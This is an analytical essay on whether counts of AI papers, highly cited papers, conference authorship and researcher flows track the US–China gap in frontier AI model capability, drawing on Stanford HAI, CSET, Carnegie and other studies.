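Counts of highly cited papers, and of papers at the leading AI conferences, track frontier capability better than the total number of AI papers does. The United States led on these counts for longer than it led on total papers, and China narrowed the gap in roughly the same years that its models were catching up. But China now matches or leads the United States on several of these counts, while American companies still have the best models.

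### Highly cited papers

Countries' shares of each year's 100 most-cited AI papers match their ranking in AI models well. By Stanford HAI's count, American institutions contributed to 64 of the 100 in 2021 and Chinese institutions to 33. By 2024 the American lead had narrowed to 46 against 41. China published more AI papers than the United States in both years, so a ranking by total papers would have put the wrong country first.

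In 2024 the United States came first on this list and China second, with Europe probably third (the United Kingdom, Germany and Switzerland had 24 papers between them, counting any joint papers more than once). The three rank in the same order by notable models in 2025, so the rank correlation is +1, compared with −0.5 for all papers. Three places are too few to prove much, and the fit gets worse further down. South Korea, third in notable models, does not appear on the chart, where the lowest entry is India with four papers.

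The timing is less convincing. China had 33 papers in 2021 and 34 in both 2022 and 2023, so almost all the narrowing of the gap through 2023 came from the fall in the American total. China's total rose only in 2024, the year a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, so the increase came too late to predict that. The American lead in 2024 also depends on how Hong Kong is counted. Stanford HAI lists it separately, with 15 papers, and if at least six of those had no author in mainland China, adding Hong Kong to China would put China ahead.

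China caught up much earlier under looser definitions of "highly cited." CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, found that China produced half as many of the top 5% of AI papers by citations as the United States in 2010 and the same number in 2019. For the top 10%, CSET's *Studying Tech Competition through Research Output* found that China moved ahead in 2016. Chinese models had not caught up with American models in 2016 or 2019.

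Researchers disagree about whether China leads on these measures. *The state of global AI research*, from CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory, ranks the United States first in highly cited articles for 2017 to 2022.

Citations partly measure publication volume, which weakens them as a forecasting tool. In CSET's data, highly cited Chinese papers got only 35% of their citations from outside China, so a country that publishes more papers also supplies more citations to its own papers.

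Citation data also arrives late. Poleg's *U.S. vs. China in Highly Cited AI Research* allows three years for citations to build up, so its series stops at 2022. Anyone forecasting the models of 2025 at the end of 2024 would have had such data only up to about 2021. Some of the citations may also be a result of capability, because researchers cite the reports on models they already use.

### Conference papers and their authors

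Conferences publish research faster than journals, since reviewers choose the papers within months. The political scientist Ding (2023) told a US congressional commission, in *China’s Challenges and Capabilities in Human Capital for General-Purpose Technologies*, that conferences may also be a better guide to top talent in a field that moves this quickly. But journals published twice as many AI papers as conferences in 2024, so they affect the national totals more.

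For a long time, the country with the most conference papers was also the country that led in AI. CSET found that China's share of papers at 13 top conferences rose from 13% in 2010 to 31% in 2019, while the American share fell from 55% to 51%. That year the two countries drew level in the top 5% of papers by citations, but the United States was still well ahead at the conferences.

The best recent data series covers the people who write papers for NeurIPS, one of the largest and most selective AI conferences. In 2019, nearly 60% of them worked in the United States, according to figures from the think tank MacroPolo quoted in *Global AI Talent Flows* (2021). Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* continues MacroPolo's work with the same method and a larger sample. It reports that the United States' share fell from 46% in 2022 to 34% in 2025,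 while China's rose from 27% to 41%.

This series fits the shrinking gap between the two countries' models better than paper totals do, but it now puts the United States second, even though every model that set an ECI record in 2025 was American.

Part of China's rise at NeurIPS may come from American companies publishing less. Google was the leading institution in Carnegie's 2022 data, but Peking University had replaced it by 2025. The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) reports a similar change in paper counts, with Tsinghua University replacing Google at the top.

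The counting rule can change which country ranks first, even at a single conference. The South China Morning Post's *‘Basically a Chinese racket’* (2026) describes an analysis of more than 5,000 papers at ICLR, another leading conference, in April 2026. China had 44% and the United States 32% under whole counting among the top 50 institutions, but they had 28.1% and 28.3% under fractional counting across the full dataset. Tsinghua contributed to 332 papers but had the lead author on only 174.

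The United States does better when papers are selected more strictly. ICLR chooses about 4% of its papers for talks, and most of the others appear as posters. AI World's *Most ICLR papers written in China* (2026) found that Chinese institutions accounted for about 40% of affiliations on the poster papers and American institutions for about 30%. On the papers with talks, the American share was about 40% and the Chinese share about 30%.

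A country's share of conference papers can also change for reasons unrelated to its research. In March 2026, NeurIPS announced that it would not review or publish papers from institutions under US sanctions and trade restrictions. It later apologized, blamed a miscommunication with its lawyers and corrected the policy. Under the original policy, China's share could have dropped within a year even if Chinese researchers had kept doing the same work.

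### Stricter tests put China ahead later

| Measure | When China passed the United States |
|---|---|
| All AI papers | 2005–06, and again after 2016–17 |
| Top 10% by citations | 2016 |
| Top 5% by citations | Level in 2019 |
| NeurIPS authors by place of work | Between 2022 and 2025 |
| 100 most-cited papers | Not by 2024 |
| Best general-purpose model | Not by December 2026 |

The table combines different databases and definitions, so the exact years matter less than the order. China tends to pass the United States later on the more selective measures. We would expect this if China's research grew faster in volume than at the very top. A country's best model is an even more selective measure, because it depends on one result from one company.

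This makes the success of the finer measures look less impressive. If China is catching up on a measure, the United States will lead on it until China passes, so the measure will match the American lead in models until then, even if the two are unrelated. The American lead in the 100 most-cited papers fell from 31 in 2021 to five in 2024, or almost nine a year. At that rate, China would lead among the papers of 2025. If American models are still ahead when those papers' citations are counted, this measure will have failed in the same way as the others.

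### Trained people

Research output is better evidence of how many skilled people a country has than of how good its models are. Carnegie's data also make it possible to separate training from retention. In 2022, 46% of NeurIPS authors had a first degree from China and 57% of those worked there. By 2025, both figures had risen:

2022: 46% × 57% = 26%
2025: 57% × 69% = 39%

These products are close to the shares of authors who work in China, 27% and 41%, so few of the authors working there did their first degrees abroad. Slightly more than half of the growth came from China training a larger share of the world's researchers, and the rest came from more of them staying.

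Counting researchers by workplace leaves out where they studied. In 2025, only 13% of the authors had a first degree from the United States, but 34% worked there. The United States had a net gain of 2,145 researchers, while China had a net loss of 1,729. American output therefore depends heavily on people who took their first degrees elsewhere, and it could fall if fewer of them came, even if teaching at American universities got no worse.

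ITIF (2024), a Washington think tank, reports that faculty and alumni of Tsinghua founded the AI companies Z.ai, Moonshot, MiniMax and Baichuan. Counting each university's papers at leading conferences might have picked out Tsinghua in advance.

### Learning from other people's methods

In 1990, the economists Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal introduced the term "absorptive capacity" for a company's ability to recognize useful outside knowledge, take it in and apply it. They argued that this ability depends largely on what the company already knows. Besides producing results, research therefore helps the people who do it learn from others.

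Suppose a rival publishes a training method with 20 steps. An engineer who has trained similar models can guess which three steps matter and what the paper leaves out. Someone without that experience may have to try all 20. Ding similarly argues that countries have difficulty absorbing foreign inventions without the unwritten know-how of the people who developed them.

This benefit probably levels off. A country needs enough experts to understand new methods, but once it has them, another 10,000 papers may not help it learn faster. That would explain why a country with twice as many papers as its rival doesn't necessarily have better models.

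Joint papers are one way to pick up unwritten know-how. In 2021, according to CSET, 28% of highly cited American AI papers and about 17% of highly cited Chinese ones were collaborations between the two countries. The same papers make up both percentages, so they also reveal the relative size of the two totals:

Chinese total ÷ American total = 28 ÷ 17 = 1.6

China therefore had about 1.6 times as many papers in the top 10%, but one in six of them had American co-authors. Across all the sciences, 33% of China's papers with foreign co-authors were highly cited, compared with 10% of its other papers. Foreign co-authors may have improved the work, or their names may have brought it more attention.

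A more direct measure of absorption is how often researchers use and adapt existing models. In *Four Facts About U.S.-China AI Competition in Science*, Trišović, Fogelson and Thompson (2026) used language models to find scientific papers whose authors had used a foundation model, not just mentioned one. By this measure, China was well ahead of the United States in 2024. It also led in fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model for a particular task, which often takes considerable data and expertise.

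The models in American papers were 2.2 times larger on average, and the papers had more scientific impact even when the models were similar in size. So the study is good evidence that Chinese researchers can use other people's models, but not that they can build better ones.

### Which kind of AI?

The total number of AI papers combines fields that have little in common. Stanford HAI counts about 118,000 computer vision papers in 2024 and 53,000 on natural language processing, the field closest to today's general-purpose models, though a paper can be in both groups. *The AI research space shapes country academic performance* (2026) also finds that image processing is the largest topic in AI research.

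China and the United States specialize in different areas of AI research. CSET grouped papers by what they cite and looked for groups with an unusually large share of one country's best work. China's strengths included computer vision and the use of AI in surveillance and industry. American strengths included transformers and deep reinforcement learning, which matter more for today's reasoning models.

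China's lead in plain article counts is also smaller in natural language processing than in AI overall. ETO lists 459,932 English-language AI articles from China and 261,681 from the United States between 2019 and 2024, a ratio of 1.8 to 1. In natural language processing, the counts are 34,592 and 29,753, a ratio of just under 1.2 to 1. Language research makes up about 11% of American AI articles and less than 8% of Chinese ones.

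Counting highly cited papers by field makes the United States look stronger still. For 2018 to 2022, CSET found that China had more highly cited papers in AI as a whole, but the United States had more in both machine learning and natural language processing, which fits the American lead in language models.

However, the Australian Strategic Policy Institute studied the same fields and years and found China ahead in machine learning and the two countries about equal in language processing. It used a different database, chose papers by keyword, split the credit for joint papers and set its citation threshold differently. So although topic counts are more relevant than totals, they are just as sensitive to method.

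Vision papers are of some use in judging a country's strength in language models, because frontier models now handle images and researchers who have trained large vision networks can transfer their skills. A country strong in computer vision could become strong in language models, but its vision papers don't show that it already is.

### What papers can't show

The computing power reported in a country's papers is a poor guide to how much the country has. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) examined the GPU capacity that researchers reported in papers at leading language-processing conferences. Of the papers involving China, 30.4% ranked in the top fifth for their year, compared with the 20% expected if all countries were equally well equipped. This was the highest share of any country, yet the United States has about seven times as much AI compute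 as China. The study covers only what researchers chose to report, and the companies with the most chips publish few details. A group can also have a lot of hardware for a conference paper but far too little to train a frontier model.

Papers reveal even less about spending, because a university and a company can publish equally good work with budgets that differ a thousandfold. They also reveal little about private data. Stanford HAI notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size of the training datasets for several of their largest models, let alone the contents.

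Large-scale engineering also produces few papers. The longest training runs last more than 100 days. Keeping thousands of chips working together for that long is very difficult, but the team that does it may have no new idea to publish. And a company can keep a finished model to itself, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview, without changing its country's paper count.

### Inventing a technology and spreading it

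Ding argues that people who compare countries pay too much attention to who invents a technology and too little to its diffusion, or how widely businesses and other organizations adopt it. A country with strong research but slow adoption has what he calls a "diffusion deficit". He cites the Soviet Union, whose technological strength observers overestimated after the Second World War because they looked mainly at its innovations.

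He tested this on China by splitting the indicators in the 2020 Global Innovation Index into two groups. On indicators of innovation, such as the quality of its top three universities, China's average world rank was 13.8, close to the United States' 11.9. On indicators of diffusion, such as links between businesses and universities, China's average rank was 47.2, compared with 26.9 for the United States.

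Papers can help measure diffusion if one looks at how widely the expertise is spread. Ding counted universities with at least one researcher who had published at a leading AI conference in 2020–21. The United States had 159 and China had 29. A country can produce many papers from a few excellent universities and still lack people who can introduce AI at ordinary companies.

Ding's argument is about which country will gain more economic growth from AI in the long run, not which will build the best model. He says that it has less bearing on matters such as military power. A lag of three to five months in models may not matter much for growth, because businesses can take years to reorganize around a new technology.

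The evidence for China's deficit is also getting old. Besides the 2020 index, Ding relied on a 2017 ranking of access to computers and communications in which China came 83rd. Trišović and colleagues found that China led in using foundation models in science by 2024, which is evidence against a deficit. But laboratories probably adopt new AI tools sooner than most factories or shops.

### Reading a headline

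A headline saying "China publishes twice as many AI papers as the United States" could be based on ETO's ratio of 1.8 to 1, although other databases give ratios up to 3.7 to 1. A reader can infer from it that Chinese institutions employ many AI researchers, that AI is a priority there, and that China is probably training many people who can follow new developments.

It doesn't follow that China produces twice as much useful research. In ETO's data, Chinese articles have an average of 22.3 citations and American ones 33.9. Multiplying by the number of articles gives total citations:

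China: 459,932 × 22.3 = 10.3 million
United States: 261,681 × 33.9 = 8.9 million

China's lead shrinks from 76% to 16%, but even the smaller lead doesn't show which country has the best model. A reader who wants to know that would need three more figures.

One measure is each country's share of papers at a leading conference, with credit for joint papers split between countries. If possible, it includes only papers on language models and reinforcement learning. This is a better guide to top researchers in the fields that matter. At ICLR in 2026, the two countries were level when papers on all topics were counted.

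Another useful measure is how much computing power each country's leading AI companies can use. National figures are easier to find, and they put the United States ahead by between five and seven to one.

The most useful figure is the capability lag, given with the date of the estimate and the tests used, because it directly measures a gap for which headline paper counts are only indirect evidence. In early December 2026, the lag was about three to five months, with the United States ahead.
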